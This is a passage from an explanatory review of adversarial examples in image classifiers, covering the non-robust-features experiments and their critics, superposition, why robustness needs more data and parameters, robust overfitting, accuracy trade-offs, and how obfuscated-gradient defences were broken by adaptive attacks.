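The more surprising experiment keeps the fragile patterns and makes everything else misleading. Ilyas and colleagues picked a wrong class for each training picture and used PGD, with an L2 budget of 0.5 on CIFAR-10, to make a standard network give that answer. They then labelled the perturbed picture with the wrong class. In one version they chose the class at random. In the other they always took the next class in a fixed order, so that every dog became a "frog". A new network trained on these pictures,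 and they tested it on clean photographs with the right labels. They also used Restricted ImageNet, a set of nine broad animal classes:

| Labels in training | Clean accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy, Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Random class, matched by the perturbation | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Next class, matched by the perturbation | 43.7% | 64.4% |

In the fixed-order pictures, a person sees dogs labeled as frogs. A network that relied on visible shapes would therefore call a clean picture of a dog a frog, and almost none of its answers would be right. But the second CIFAR-10 network gave the right answer for 43.7% of clean pictures and the shifted answer for only 16.2%. If the perturbations had exploited quirks of the first network, or tiny pockets scattered like the rational numbers, the second network would have learned nothing from them about clean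 pictures.

A control in which a robust network supplied the perturbations gave the opposite result. The new network gave the right answer for 5.8% of the pictures and the shifted answer for 65.5%. These perturbations carried few fragile patterns, so the network learned from the visible objects.

Critics looked for other explanations, and the online journal *Distill* published several of their replies in August 2019. In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) noted that a perturbation might add a faint trace of a robust feature. When labels are random, even a faint trace helps, because the visible objects don't predict the label. He calculated that robust features could account for at least 23.5 of the 88 percentage points of accuracy in the random-label version. The original researchers explain in their reply, *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019), that the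 fixed-order version guards against this. In that version, the robust features of a dog go with the label "frog", so a network that relies on them gets clean dogs wrong.

Another critic, Eric Wallace, suggested that the second network was copying the first, a process called distillation. Engstrom and colleagues answer that the experiment also works when the two networks have different architectures, so the second can't be copying weights. It could be copying features, as their theory proposes. If the first network associates green backgrounds with frogs, another network trained on its mistakes can learn the same association, which helps on clean pictures only because many frogs really are photographed on green.

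The formal definition of a useful non-robust feature includes features whose fragile part predicts nothing, a weakness that the experiment avoids. One example is the sum of a robust feature, such as furriness, and a thousand times the brightness of a corner pixel that is black in every natural picture. The sum equals furriness on natural data, so it is useful, but an attacker can reverse it by brightening that pixel, so it is non-robust. An attack on this feature would change only the useless part, and a network trained on the relabelled pictures would learn the wrong class for furry animals. The 43.7% result therefore supports the stronger claim that the fragile part itself predicts the label.

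### Why examples made for one network fool another

If fragile patterns belong to the data, two networks trained on separate samples can learn the same ones. A perturbation that reverses a pattern for one network then also reverses it for the other. This explains why adversarial digits transferred in 2013 between networks trained on different halves of MNIST. The LessWrong essay *ironing out the squiggles* compares networks to hastily written programs, which have bugs wherever nobody tested them. But two such programs are unlikely to share the same bugs.

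Ilyas and colleagues tested the explanation with five architectures. They trained each on the relabelled pictures made with a ResNet-50, then measured how often adversarial examples for that ResNet-50 fooled a normally trained network of each architecture. Architectures that learned more from the relabelled pictures were also easier to fool by transfer. The sample is small, and the correlation could partly reflect similarity between architectures. Some theorems on implicit bias also imply that adversarial examples transfer, because they derive the perturbation from the training data or its clusters.

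### Adversarial examples that teach nothing

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, showed that an attacker can also find perturbations without useful patterns. He trained one ResNet-18 as the target and ten more from different random starting weights. At each step, his attack pushed the target towards a wrong class while pushing the other ten towards the right one. He then repeated the fixed-order experiment. With an L-infinity budget of 8/255, the results on CIFAR-10 were:

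| Attack | Fools the target | Fools a newly trained network | Right answers after training on relabelled pictures | Shifted answers after the same training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PGD | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's attack | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |

Nakkiran's examples fooled the target network almost every time but hardly ever transferred to other networks, including those that played no part in making them. Networks trained on these examples learned to match the visible objects to the shifted labels, as a person would. In his L-infinity test with ordinary PGD examples, the new network also followed the visible objects more often than the fragile patterns. This qualifies the original result, because networks don't always prefer fragile patterns.

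Nakkiran also built a problem with no fragile patterns in the data. Every picture is all black (each pixel $-1$) or all white (each pixel $+1$), with a little noise added, and 10% of the labels are wrong. A linear classifier can withstand L-infinity changes of up to 0.9. When a ResNet-18 was trained on 10,000 pictures until it fitted 99.9% of the labels, changes of 0.01 flipped its classification of almost every test picture. The network was still robust after one pass through the data, but became fragile by memorising the wrong labels, much like the support vector machine that Tanay and Griffin trained on partly corrupted pictures.

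Engstrom and colleagues accept both results. They say they never meant to attribute all adversarial examples to useful patterns, only to show that some would remain even without bugs such as overfitting. They also think Nakkiran's attack supports their account of transfer, since the examples that didn't transfer were also the ones networks learned nothing from.

### Patterns that other ways of learning ignore

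Li, Wang and colleagues doubt that the fragile patterns should be called useful. They made CIFAR-10 pictures using either an ordinary or a robust network as the filter, then trained new networks on them without labels. They trained with contrastive learning (matching altered copies of the same picture), masked image modelling (filling in hidden patches) and diffusion (removing noise). A simple classifier then labelled pictures using what each network had learned.

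Li, Wang and colleagues divided each accuracy by the accuracy the same method reached with ordinary pictures, then took the lowest ratio among these three methods and standard training with labels. It was 0.791 for the robust patterns and 0.307 for the non-robust ones. Adversarial examples also transferred poorly between networks trained by different methods, even those with the same architecture, but well between different architectures trained with labels. The researchers conclude that the fragile patterns are shortcuts specific to one way of learning.

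Ilyas and colleagues call a pattern useful if it helps predict the label on clean pictures, and the patterns still do that. But a network that learns by filling in missing patches gains little from learning a pattern too faint to see, even if the pattern predicts the label. The transfer result is a stronger objection to their account, because it shows that patterns in the data aren't enough to make two networks share a weakness. The networks' training objectives must also reward the same patterns.

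Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021) propose in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* that many fragile patterns are small, highly predictive parts of things people recognise, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) reports that fragile patterns are also common in biomedical images.

### How many adversarial examples are bugs?

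In January 2026, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues, in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, estimated how many attacks use patterns in the data and how many exploit quirks of a single network, which they call adversarial bugs. They trained four more copies of the attacked network from different random starting weights and averaged the copies' outputs, written $\tilde f$. For a clean picture $x$ and its adversarial version $x'$, they calculated

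$$JS_\Delta = \frac{JS\big(\tilde f(x),\, \tilde f(x')\big)}{\text{average } JS \text{ between clean pictures of the two classes}}$$

where $JS$ is the Jensen–Shannon distance, a measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. A value near 1 means that the copies' outputs changed as much as they would between real pictures of the two classes. A value near 0 means that the attack affected only the network it targeted. The table gives the share of successful PGD attacks on CIFAR-10 with a value below 0.1:

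| L-infinity budget | Standard training | Sharpness-aware training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 64.3% | 27.8% | – |
| 3/255 | 39.6% | 16.2% | – |
| 5/255 | 14.5% | 3.8% | 42.8% |
| 8/255 | 0.2% | 0.2% | 36.6% |
| 16/255 | – | – | 24.5% |
| 32/255 | – | – | 3.5% |

At the usual budget of 8/255, nearly every successful attack on the standard network also changed the copies' outputs. At 1/255, most did not. Bugs often require smaller changes, but PGD moves to shared patterns once the budget is large enough. Bugs may therefore still exist at 8/255, even though PGD rarely finds them.

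The two kinds of example also behave differently. Crawford and colleagues applied the small random crops, rotations and colour changes that they had used in training. Ordinary PGD examples kept their wrong label 95.1% of the time, while examples made by Nakkiran's method returned to the right label 85.7% of the time. In the examples they plotted, bugs lay in narrow dips in the loss. Sharpness-aware training, which looks for weights whose loss stays low when the weights change slightly, made bugs rarer but didn't make the shared patterns harder to reverse. Reversing those patterns took an average L-infinity change of 0.013, about three brightness levels, with or without sharpness-aware training, compared with 0.051 after adversarial training.

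The measure counts whatever the copies share as a pattern in the data, but copies with the same architecture, data and optimiser could also share a weakness that comes from how they were trained. Crawford and colleagues partly checked this by training new networks on fixed-order relabelled pictures. A new network trained on transferable examples labelled 33.4% of clean pictures correctly, while one trained on examples designed not to transfer labelled 7.8% correctly, which is below chance.

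### Too many features in too few dimensions

Another proposal locates the weakness in how a network stores what it has learned. In this work, a feature is a direction in the space of a layer's activations, such as the direction that represents "has whiskers". A layer with $d$ dimensions can hold at most $d$ perpendicular directions, but it can represent more features if their directions overlap slightly. Researchers call this superposition. Suppose feature $i$ has direction $v_i$ and strength $a_i$, and each direction has length 1. A network that measures feature $j$ by projecting the activations $h$ onto $v_j$ gets

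$$v_j\cdot h = a_j + \sum_{i\neq j} a_i\,(v_j\cdot v_i)$$

Other features that overlap with "whiskers" interfere with the whiskers reading, and their contributions add up. The total is usually small because only a few features are active in any natural picture, but an attacker can activate many at once. If 100 features each overlap with "whiskers" by 0.1, raising each by 0.1 adds 1 to the whiskers reading. Small changes to thousands of pixels add up in a weighted sum in the same way.

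In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) argue that superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has units, could be the main cause of adversarial examples. They trained toy networks to compress 100 features into 20 hidden units and then reconstruct them. When each feature was active less often, the networks stored more features and generally became more vulnerable. Adversarial training reduced the number of stored features.

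Their evidence from real networks is weaker, since nobody can yet change superposition directly in an image classifier. They used sparse autoencoders, which reconstruct a layer's activations from a few features at a time, and assumed that a larger reconstruction error meant more superposition. The error was lower for adversarially trained ResNet-18s than for ordinary ones. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, objects that nobody has ruled out other influences on this error. For example, adversarial training might simplify the activations in some other way.

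*Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) tested the mechanism more directly. In its artificial task, the right class is the one with the most evidence in the input, so the researchers could check whether a perturbation had changed the right answer. When the hidden layer had as many dimensions as there were classes, 1,000 attacks produced no adversarial examples. With fewer dimensions, attacks succeeded, and PGD's perturbations closely matched the direction calculated from the overlaps (cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97).

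The same experiments suggest that attacks also transfer because different networks arrange their features in similar ways. When the inputs for different classes were unrelated, networks arranged their features differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred. The rate was 98% when correlations between the classes forced every network into nearly the same arrangement.

The explanation fits ordinary image classifiers less well. Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers on CIFAR-10 with a narrow layer before the output, and compared each attack's effect on the other eight classes with the effect calculated from the overlaps. The correlation was 0.89 when the layer had two dimensions but 0.16 when it had ten, enough for every class to have its own direction. Attacks still succeeded with ten dimensions, so interference between classes can't be the whole cause. Strong weight decay raised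 the correlation again, even without a narrow layer. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient for fragility but don't claim it is necessary.

Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, connects the proposal about fragile patterns to the one about superposition. He gave a toy network 30 strong features and 70 faint ones. Adversarial training made it drop all the faint features and none of the strong ones. The network then had fewer features to store, which reduced superposition. The set-up made that result likely, because the attack's budget was several times larger than the highest value a faint feature could take.

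### Data or training?

The account of Ilyas and colleagues fits with the view that training causes fragility, because the data contain fragile patterns and the training objective rewards using them. Li and Li (2024), in *Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness*, proved a version of this for artificial data in which each class has sparse robust features and dense non-robust features. Gradient descent mainly learns the non-robust features, while adversarial training suppresses them and strengthens the robust ones.

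The relabelling experiment is stronger evidence against some training explanations than others. If PGD mostly exploited random weights that training never changed, its perturbations would be unrelated to the classes, and another network couldn't learn to recognise clean pictures from them. Feature averaging fits the result more easily, because its perturbation contains a little of every cluster in the target class. This mixture is a real pattern, even though a network needn't have combined the clusters.

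The two accounts differ most clearly on data where the most accurate classifier is also robust. If networks use fragile patterns only because these improve accuracy, they should be robust on such data. But the convolutional networks that Richardson and Weiss trained on generated faces were not robust. Ilyas and colleagues themselves describe a similar case, in which a perfectly accurate and robust classifier exists but standard training finds an accurate but fragile one. The fragile pattern is in the data, but a robust classifier can be just as accurate without it, so the network's use of it must result from training.

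The accounts also differ on what should happen when researchers remove the fragile patterns. If the data were the whole cause, networks trained on the filtered pictures should be about as robust as the adversarially trained network used to filter them. When Crawford and colleagues repeated the experiment, robust accuracy at 8/255 was 2.0%, compared with 61.6% for the adversarially trained network. Bugs explain little of the gap, since fewer than 10% of the successful attacks had a $JS_\Delta$ below 0.1. Most attacks reversed patterns that the copies shared, at budgets similar to those that work on ordinary networks. Crawford and colleagues think that robust features are partly made of fragile ones, which would let standard training recover the fragile parts even from filtered pictures.

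## Why does robustness need more data and larger networks than accuracy?

Even adversarially trained networks are much less accurate under attack than on clean pictures, partly because robustness takes more data to learn than accuracy does. On CIFAR-10, networks become robust on the training pictures but are much less robust on new ones, and adding generated pictures to the training set narrows that gap. Robustness may also require larger networks, more computation and some loss of accuracy on clean pictures, but the arguments for these claims rely more on theorems whose assumptions may not hold for photographs.

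### One example for accuracy, several for robustness

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, compared how many examples accuracy and robustness need in a simple model. An input with label $y$, either $+1$ or $-1$, is

$$x = y\,\theta + \sigma g$$

Here $\theta$ is the average of the positive class, with $d$ coordinates, and $g$ is bell-curve noise drawn separately for each coordinate.

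Suppose that $d$ is 3,072, every coordinate of $\theta$ is $+1$ or $-1$, and $\sigma$ is 4.8. Each coordinate is only weak evidence of the label, because the noise is nearly five times as large as the signal, but the evidence adds up over 3,072 coordinates. A learner can multiply a single example by its label and use the result as the weights of a linear classifier, which then labels about 99% of new inputs correctly.

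An attacker who can change each coordinate by 0.25 cuts the classifier's accuracy to about 50%. The weights are mostly noise, and about 42% of them have the wrong sign. The effects of this noise largely cancel on clean inputs, but they add up under attack because the attacker can shift the score by $\epsilon\|w\|_1$, and noise makes the weights larger. Averaging several examples removes much of the noise. With five examples, the classifier is more than 99% accurate under the same attack. If the attacker can change each coordinate by 0.5, the classifier needs 14 examples to reach that accuracy.

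For larger $d$, Schmidt and colleagues let the noise grow like $d^{1/4}$, so that one example is still enough for 99% clean accuracy. The number of examples needed for robustness then grows like $\epsilon^2\sqrt d$, apart from a logarithmic factor. No algorithm can do better, even with unlimited computing power. The attacker can take the best estimate of $\theta$ that the learner's examples support, subtract it from every positive input and add it to every negative one. Given what the learner can know, both classes are then centred on zero, so no rule separates them. When examples are few, the estimate is small in every coordinate, so the change fits within the attacker's budget. The same perturbations work against every algorithm that learned from those examples, which is another possible reason why adversarial examples transfer between models.

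How much extra data robustness needs depends on the kind of data. In a second model, every coordinate is exactly $+1$ or $-1$ and matches the class's pattern slightly more often than not. Linear classifiers again need many more examples to become robust. But a classifier that first rounds each coordinate to the nearer of the two values erases any change smaller than 1, so a single example is enough. MNIST digits are nearly black and white, and a similar thresholding step greatly reduced the data a network needed to classify them robustly. On CIFAR-10, thresholding made no significant difference.

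The training algorithm also affects how well robustness carries over to new data. Tsilivis and colleagues studied a bound on the gap between robust error on training data and on new data. For a linear classifier with a limit on the L2 norm of its weights, an L-infinity attack adds a term to this bound that grows like $\sqrt d$. If the limit is on the L1 norm instead, the added term doesn't grow with $d$. The researchers also wrote each weight as the difference of two squares, which leaves the set of possible classifiers unchanged but alters which one gradient descent reaches. In their simulations with L-infinity attacks, this change alone made the classifier generalise better.

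Robustness also needs more data than accuracy on real pictures. When Schmidt and colleagues trained networks on SVHN, a collection of more than 600,000 photographs of house numbers, clean accuracy levelled off with far fewer examples than robust accuracy did. On CIFAR-10, an adversarially trained network classified almost all the training pictures correctly under attack, but only 47% of the test pictures. Without an attack, it classified about 87% of the test pictures correctly, so most of the failure to generalise appeared only under attack.

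Some of the extra examples can be unlabelled. Zhai, Cai and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data*, split robust error into a part for wrong answers on clean inputs and a part for answers that change under perturbation. Measuring the second part doesn't require the right answer, so a network can use unlabelled images to learn to keep its answers stable. Adding such images to training improved robustness on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

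### Robust overfitting

Longer standard training usually doesn't make a network worse on test pictures. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found that longer adversarial training can reduce robust accuracy on test pictures, which they called robust overfitting. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, robust accuracy under PGD peaked at 56.8% shortly after the first cut in the learning rate, then fell to 48.6% by the end of training, even though robust loss on the training pictures kept falling throughout. On ImageNet at 4/255, robust accuracy fell from 37.3% to 14.5%.

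The simplest remedy is to stop training early and keep the checkpoint with the best robust accuracy on held-out pictures. With early stopping, plain adversarial training matched TRADES, a newer method that balances clean and robust error and had seemed substantially better. Rice and colleagues concluded that early stopping could match nearly all the recent gains from new algorithms. Weight penalties and the usual ways of altering training pictures did no better than early stopping, and larger networks did not prevent the decline in robust accuracy. According to *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025), the decline is steeper at larger perturbation budgets and fairly mild at 2/255.

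More data largely removes the problem. Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, added pictures generated by a diffusion model. They kept the number of training steps fixed, so any difference came from the variety of the pictures. The table gives robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack at 8/255:

| Generated pictures | Best checkpoint | Last epoch |
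|---|---|---|
| None | 54.37% | 45.29% |
| 50,000 | 55.71% | 48.85% |
| 200,000 | 59.91% | 59.11% |
| 500,000 | 62.76% | 62.77% |
| 50 million | 64.53% | 64.51% |

This supports the claim that robustness needs more examples, but it complicates the theory. The diffusion model learned only from CIFAR-10's own 50,000 training pictures, so its output can't contain information that those pictures lack, apart from what the model's design contributes. Schmidt and colleagues' lower bound concerns information missing from the training set, which generated data can't supply. The 50,000 pictures must therefore have contained more useful information about robustness than adversarial training had extracted from them.

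The training objective may be part of the reason. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) replaces the usual inner attack, which maximises the loss, with one that aims directly at a wrong answer. In its experiments, robust overfitting disappeared.

Another possible cause is that some training pictures are too hard for a given network to learn robustly. For *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*, Lee and Chung (2026) trained 60 networks of each of four designs, using six methods of robust training. They counted the CIFAR-10 training pictures that all 60 networks of a design got wrong when each was at its peak robust accuracy. There were 8,979 for the small MobileNet-V2, 5,217 for ResNet-18 and 1,559 for the largest network, a WideResNet.

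In their theoretical model, the network can't represent the robust feature that identifies such a picture, so further training can reduce the loss on that picture only by memorising noise. The memorised noise eventually outweighs the robust patterns the network has learned from other pictures. The counts suggest that size matters for robustness, but a shortage of capacity is unlikely to be the only cause of robust overfitting, since Rice and colleagues saw it in larger networks as well.

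### How many parameters a smooth fit takes

The best-known theorem about size concerns smoothness. A function's Lipschitz constant is the most its output can change per unit of distance between inputs, so a function with a small constant is hard to attack. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved that fitting $n$ noisy labels in $d$ dimensions with $p$ parameters requires

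$$\mathrm{Lip}(f) \gtrsim \sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}}$$

A model needs only about $n$ parameters to fit the labels of $n$ training examples, but about $nd$ to fit them smoothly, where $d$ is the number of input dimensions. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images with 3,072 values each, so $nd$ is about 154 million. This estimate leaves out logarithmic factors and a factor that depends on how closely the model fits the noise.

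The idea of the proof is to ask how likely a function is to fit the data by luck.

1. Choose a function with Lipschitz constant $L$ before drawing any data. If the inputs concentrate as they do on a high-dimensional sphere, the function's output is nearly the same for almost all of them. The chance that it gives clearly different outputs for randomly labelled examples is therefore tiny, about $e^{-d/L^2}$ per example.
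2. The chance that it fits all $n$ examples is about $e^{-nd/L^2}$.
3. A model with $p$ parameters can represent roughly $e^p$ meaningfully different functions. For one of them to fit, $p$ has to be at least about $nd/L^2$.

The theorem assumes that the inputs concentrate strongly (isoperimetry), that the labels contain noise the model fits, and that the parameter values aren't astronomically large. Without noise, a small, smooth model might fit the data exactly. The bound also doesn't apply if training stops before the model fits the noise, and Bubeck and Sellke point out that early stopping improved robustness in the experiments of Rice and colleagues.

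Having enough parameters doesn't make a network robust. Bubeck and Sellke show this unintentionally when they prove that their bound is nearly the best possible. They build a smooth function with $n(d+1)$ parameters by storing every training example and placing a small bump around each:

$$f(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} g(\|x - x_i\|)\,y_i$$

The bump $g$ equals 1 at distance 0 and falls to 0 at distance 1. For random points on a high-dimensional sphere, a new input is almost certainly more than distance 1 from every stored example, so the function outputs 0 whatever the correct label is. It therefore fits the training data robustly but does not generalize.

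The bound is also too weak to explain the fragility of real networks. If we scale the inputs to length 1 and the labels to $+1$ and $-1$, and ignore the omitted factors, a model with 50,000 parameters has a Lipschitz constant of at least 55. That guarantees its answer within at most 1.8% of an input's length, which is close to the standard L2 budget. But a ResNet-18 has about 11 million parameters, so the bound is only 3.7, which would allow a guarantee out to 27%. Standard ResNet-18s fail at far smaller distances, so a lack of parameters in this sense can't be the reason.

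The relevant $d$ may be much smaller than 3,072. One estimate for CIFAR-10 classes suggests that photographs vary in only about 20 independent ways, which would reduce the required size to about a million parameters. For MNIST, Bubeck and Sellke similarly used an effective dimension between 15 and 150, for which their law gives one to ten million parameters. In MNIST experiments by Mądry and colleagues, robust accuracy jumped from about 10% to 90% at around 200,000 parameters and reached 95% at around three million. For ImageNet, Bubeck and Sellke estimate 10 to 100 billion parameters, at least ten times the size of the robust networks of 2021. They call these comparisons highly speculative.

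Later work has tested how much the law depends on its assumptions:

- **Concentration.** *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) shows that for general data, about $n$ parameters may be enough for a smooth fit. The bound that holds for every distribution is of order $n^{1/d}$, which for CIFAR-10 is about 1.004 and so rules out almost nothing. *A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates* (2026) recovers the original bound under a weaker form of concentration, with an extra condition on the model's capacity.
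- **Size of the weights.** Networks with three layers and enormous weights can violate the law. In July 2026, Shmalo (2026), in *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights*, proved that two-layer ReLU networks can't, apart from a logarithmic factor. Each neuron puts a crease in the function, and creases in different places can't cancel, so large weights always make the function steep somewhere. A smooth fit takes roughly one neuron per training example.
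- **Scores and answers.** Doubling a classifier's scores doubles its Lipschitz constant without changing any answer. von Berg, Fono and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Robustness*, therefore used the average distance from an input to the decision boundary. They again found that a model needs about $nd$ parameters to fit noisy labels and keep this distance large. In their experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10, wider networks were more stable.

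*Does Order Matter* (More, Das and colleagues, 2026) connects the law to robust overfitting. Nobody can predict label noise on new data, so a smooth model that fits the noise in its training set must have a higher robust loss on new inputs than on training inputs.

In practice, size and data partly substitute for each other. In *Robust Learning Meets Generative Models* (2021), a ResNet-18 trained with generated pictures had higher robust accuracy than a network 16 times larger trained without them. Size helps more when data are plentiful. With 50 million generated pictures, Wang and colleagues reached 67.17% robust accuracy with a network of about 36 million parameters and 70.69% with one of about 267 million, though the larger network also trained for more epochs. In earlier work that used only the 50,000 photographs, the same larger design reached 57.14%, although it exceeds the 154 million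 parameters in the CIFAR-10 calculation.

### A robust classifier that nobody can find

Even with enough data and parameters, finding a robust classifier might take too much computation. *Adversarial examples from computational constraints* (Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn, 2018) lists four possible reasons why known classifiers were fragile: no robust classifier exists, finding one takes too much data, finding one takes too much computation, or researchers haven't found the right algorithm.

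One argument against a shortage of data as the general explanation starts with a finite list of candidate classifiers. If one of them is robust, a learner can find a robust classifier by testing every candidate under attack and keeping the best. The number of examples needed grows only with the logarithm of the list's length, and in the model of Schmidt and colleagues it is at most about $d$. But testing every candidate may take exponential time.

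For some data, there is no practical shortcut. Bubeck and colleagues built an example in three steps.

1. Hide a low-dimensional subspace in a space of $d$ dimensions. Outside the subspace, both classes are ordinary bell-curve noise.
2. Inside it, the inputs of each class cluster around a comb of values, and the teeth of one comb lie between the teeth of the other. The values are chosen so that each comb has the same average, variance and many higher moments as a bell curve. Someone who knows the subspace can separate the classes robustly, while someone who doesn't sees what looks like noise in almost every direction.
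3. Add one coordinate that equals 0 for the first class and a small number $\rho$ for the second.

The extra coordinate makes accuracy easy because a linear classifier can read the label from it. An attacker who can move an input by more than $\rho$ makes that coordinate useless, and the learner then has to find the hidden subspace. About $d$ examples contain enough information to find it, but Bubeck and colleagues proved that any algorithm that learns only from averages over the data needs exponentially many. Such algorithms include most common methods, including gradient descent.

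The proof doesn't cover methods such as nearest neighbour, which use individual examples. *Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators* (Bubeck, Lee and colleagues, 2018) used cryptography to cover these methods too. In its example, one class consists of random bits and the other of bits from a generator built on two secret prime numbers. Anyone who knows the primes can tell the classes apart, even after changes comparable in size to the inputs. Without the primes, no efficient algorithm can do much better than guessing, if a standard cryptographic assumption holds.

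These examples prove that accuracy can be easy while robustness is out of reach, but they were designed to hide the robust pattern. Nobody has proved anything similar for photographs, and Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn call this the most important open question for their thesis. Progress since 2018 suggests that the right algorithm and more data were at least part of what was missing. Bubeck and colleagues noted that year that the best defence on CIFAR-10 had a robust accuracy below 50%. Five years later, Wang and colleagues passed 70% with the same basic training method.

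Limits on an attacker's computing power could also protect a classifier. *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness* (2019) constructs learning problems in which adversarial examples exist but an attacker with limited computing power can rarely find them. Current image classifiers lack this protection, since a few gradient steps are usually enough to find an adversarial example.

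### Does robustness have to cost accuracy?

Robust networks are also less accurate on clean pictures. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports that they score 3.5 to 17.5 percentage points lower on average than standard networks of similar design, depending on the benchmark. The gap could come from too little data or too small a network, or accuracy and robustness could conflict however good the training is.

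*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) gives an example in which accuracy and robustness conflict. Each input has one reliable feature, which matches the label ($+1$ or $-1$) 95% of the time. It also has many weak features, each equal to the label times a small number $\eta$, plus Gaussian noise with standard deviation 1. With 3,072 weak features and $\eta = 0.054$, a single weak feature is almost useless for predicting the label. But averaging them all reduces the noise to 0.018 and leaves the signal at $\pm 0.054$, so the sign of the average matches the label about 99.9% of the time.

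An attacker who can change every feature by up to $2\eta$, or about 0.11, can move the average weak feature of a positive input from $+0.054$ to $-0.054$, its value for a negative input. Under this attack, a classifier that uses the average is wrong 99.87% of the time. A classifier that uses only the reliable feature is right 95% of the time, with or without the attack, because a change of 0.11 can't turn $+1$ into $-1$.

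No cleverer combination of the features avoids the choice. After the attack, 95% of positive inputs have a positive reliable feature and weak features typical of the negative class. In clean data, that combination almost always means a negative input whose reliable feature happens to be wrong. An accurate classifier has to answer "negative" there, and so it gets the attacked inputs wrong. If the reliable feature is right with probability $q$ and the classifier's clean error is $\delta$, its robust accuracy is at most

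$$\frac{q}{1-q}\,\delta$$

When $q$ is 95%, a classifier that is 99% accurate on clean inputs has a robust accuracy of at most 19%. More data can't raise this limit, because it applies even to someone who knows the distribution exactly. The weak features are the kind of non-robust features that Ilyas and colleagues later looked for in photographs.

In other models, more data can even widen the gap in clean error between robust and standard classifiers. Chen, Min and colleagues (2020) proved in *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap* that extra examples have this effect at first for some simple distributions under L-infinity attacks.

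Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, replied that real image data don't force a choice between accuracy and robustness. They found that the closest two images from different classes in CIFAR-10's training set were 0.211 apart in L-infinity distance, or about 54 brightness levels. The usual limit on perturbations, eight levels, is less than a third of the distance to the midpoint between even these two images. They also proved that if two classes are at least $2r$ apart everywhere, a classifier that compares an input's distances to the classes is perfectly accurate and withstands every perturbation smaller than $r$.

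The measurement is weaker evidence than it looks, because in high dimensions almost any finite sample appears well separated. In 50,000 examples drawn from the model of Tsipras and colleagues, the closest pair from different classes would typically be about 3.8 apart, some 35 times the largest change the attacker can make. Yet accuracy and robustness provably conflict in that model. The theorem of Yang and colleagues requires the gap to hold for every possible picture, which no sample can establish.

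People can still label photographs after changes of 8/255, which is a better reason to doubt that the trade-off is forced for photographs. In the model of Tsipras and colleagues, the attack destroys information, so nobody could recover the label from the weak features, whereas a cat's ears and tail are still visible in an attacked photograph. A classifier that is both accurate and robust at this budget therefore probably exists, though training may not be able to find it with the available data. Yang and colleagues attributed the measured loss of accuracy to training methods that either left the network's output too steep around the data or generalised poorly. Networks generalised better when they added dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, to robust training methods.

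## How far has adversarial training closed the gap?

On the most widely used test, adversarial training has closed about four-fifths of the gap between clean and robust accuracy. A network with standard training classifies about 95% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly, but none under attack at 8/255. Mądry and colleagues' network reduced this gap to about 40 percentage points in 2017, and the best network of 2024 reduced it to 20. Progress has been very slow since then. The gap is wider on harder data sets, and robust networks still lose some clean accuracy.

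Most other defences did far worse, and many of them only made adversarial examples harder to find.

### Defences that hid the gradient

Many early defences looked strong because their designers had tested them only against attacks that were weak or weren't tailored to the defence. Some were detectors, which try to flag adversarial inputs instead of labelling them correctly. According to *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026), Carlini and Wagner evaded ten proposed detectors with adaptive attacks, which are designed for a particular defence.

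Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences accepted that year at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. None had mathematical guarantees, but their designers claimed they worked even against an attacker with full access to the network. Seven relied on "obfuscated gradients", depriving the attacker of a usable gradient without removing the adversarial examples. Athalye and colleagues broke six of the seven completely and one partially, within the perturbation limits the designers had chosen, and reduced the accuracy of four to 0%.

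Some defences hide the gradient by cleaning up the picture first. Suppose that a program $g$ rounds every brightness value to one of a few levels before the network $f$ classifies the picture. A tiny change usually leaves the rounded picture as it was, so the gradient is zero. But $g(x)$ looks much like $x$. The attacker can therefore use the real rounding step to calculate the network's answer, and ignore that step when calculating the gradient:

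$$\nabla_x f(g(x)) \approx \nabla_z f(z)\,\Big|_{z=g(x)}$$

Other defences make random changes to the picture or the network, so the gradient from a single run is unreliable. The attacker can average it over $n$ runs, where $r_i$ stands for the random choices in run $i$:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\nabla_x f_{r_i}(x)$$

A few defences run the image through so many rounds of computation that the gradient shrinks to nothing or becomes enormous. An attacker can get around this by describing the image with different variables and searching over those.

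Athalye and colleagues also listed signs that a defence is hiding its gradient. A one-step attack shouldn't do better than a multi-step one, nor should an attacker without access to the network do better than one with access. With no limit on the perturbation, an attack should always succeed, because the attacker can replace the whole picture. If the results break one of these rules, the attack is probably failing for technical reasons.

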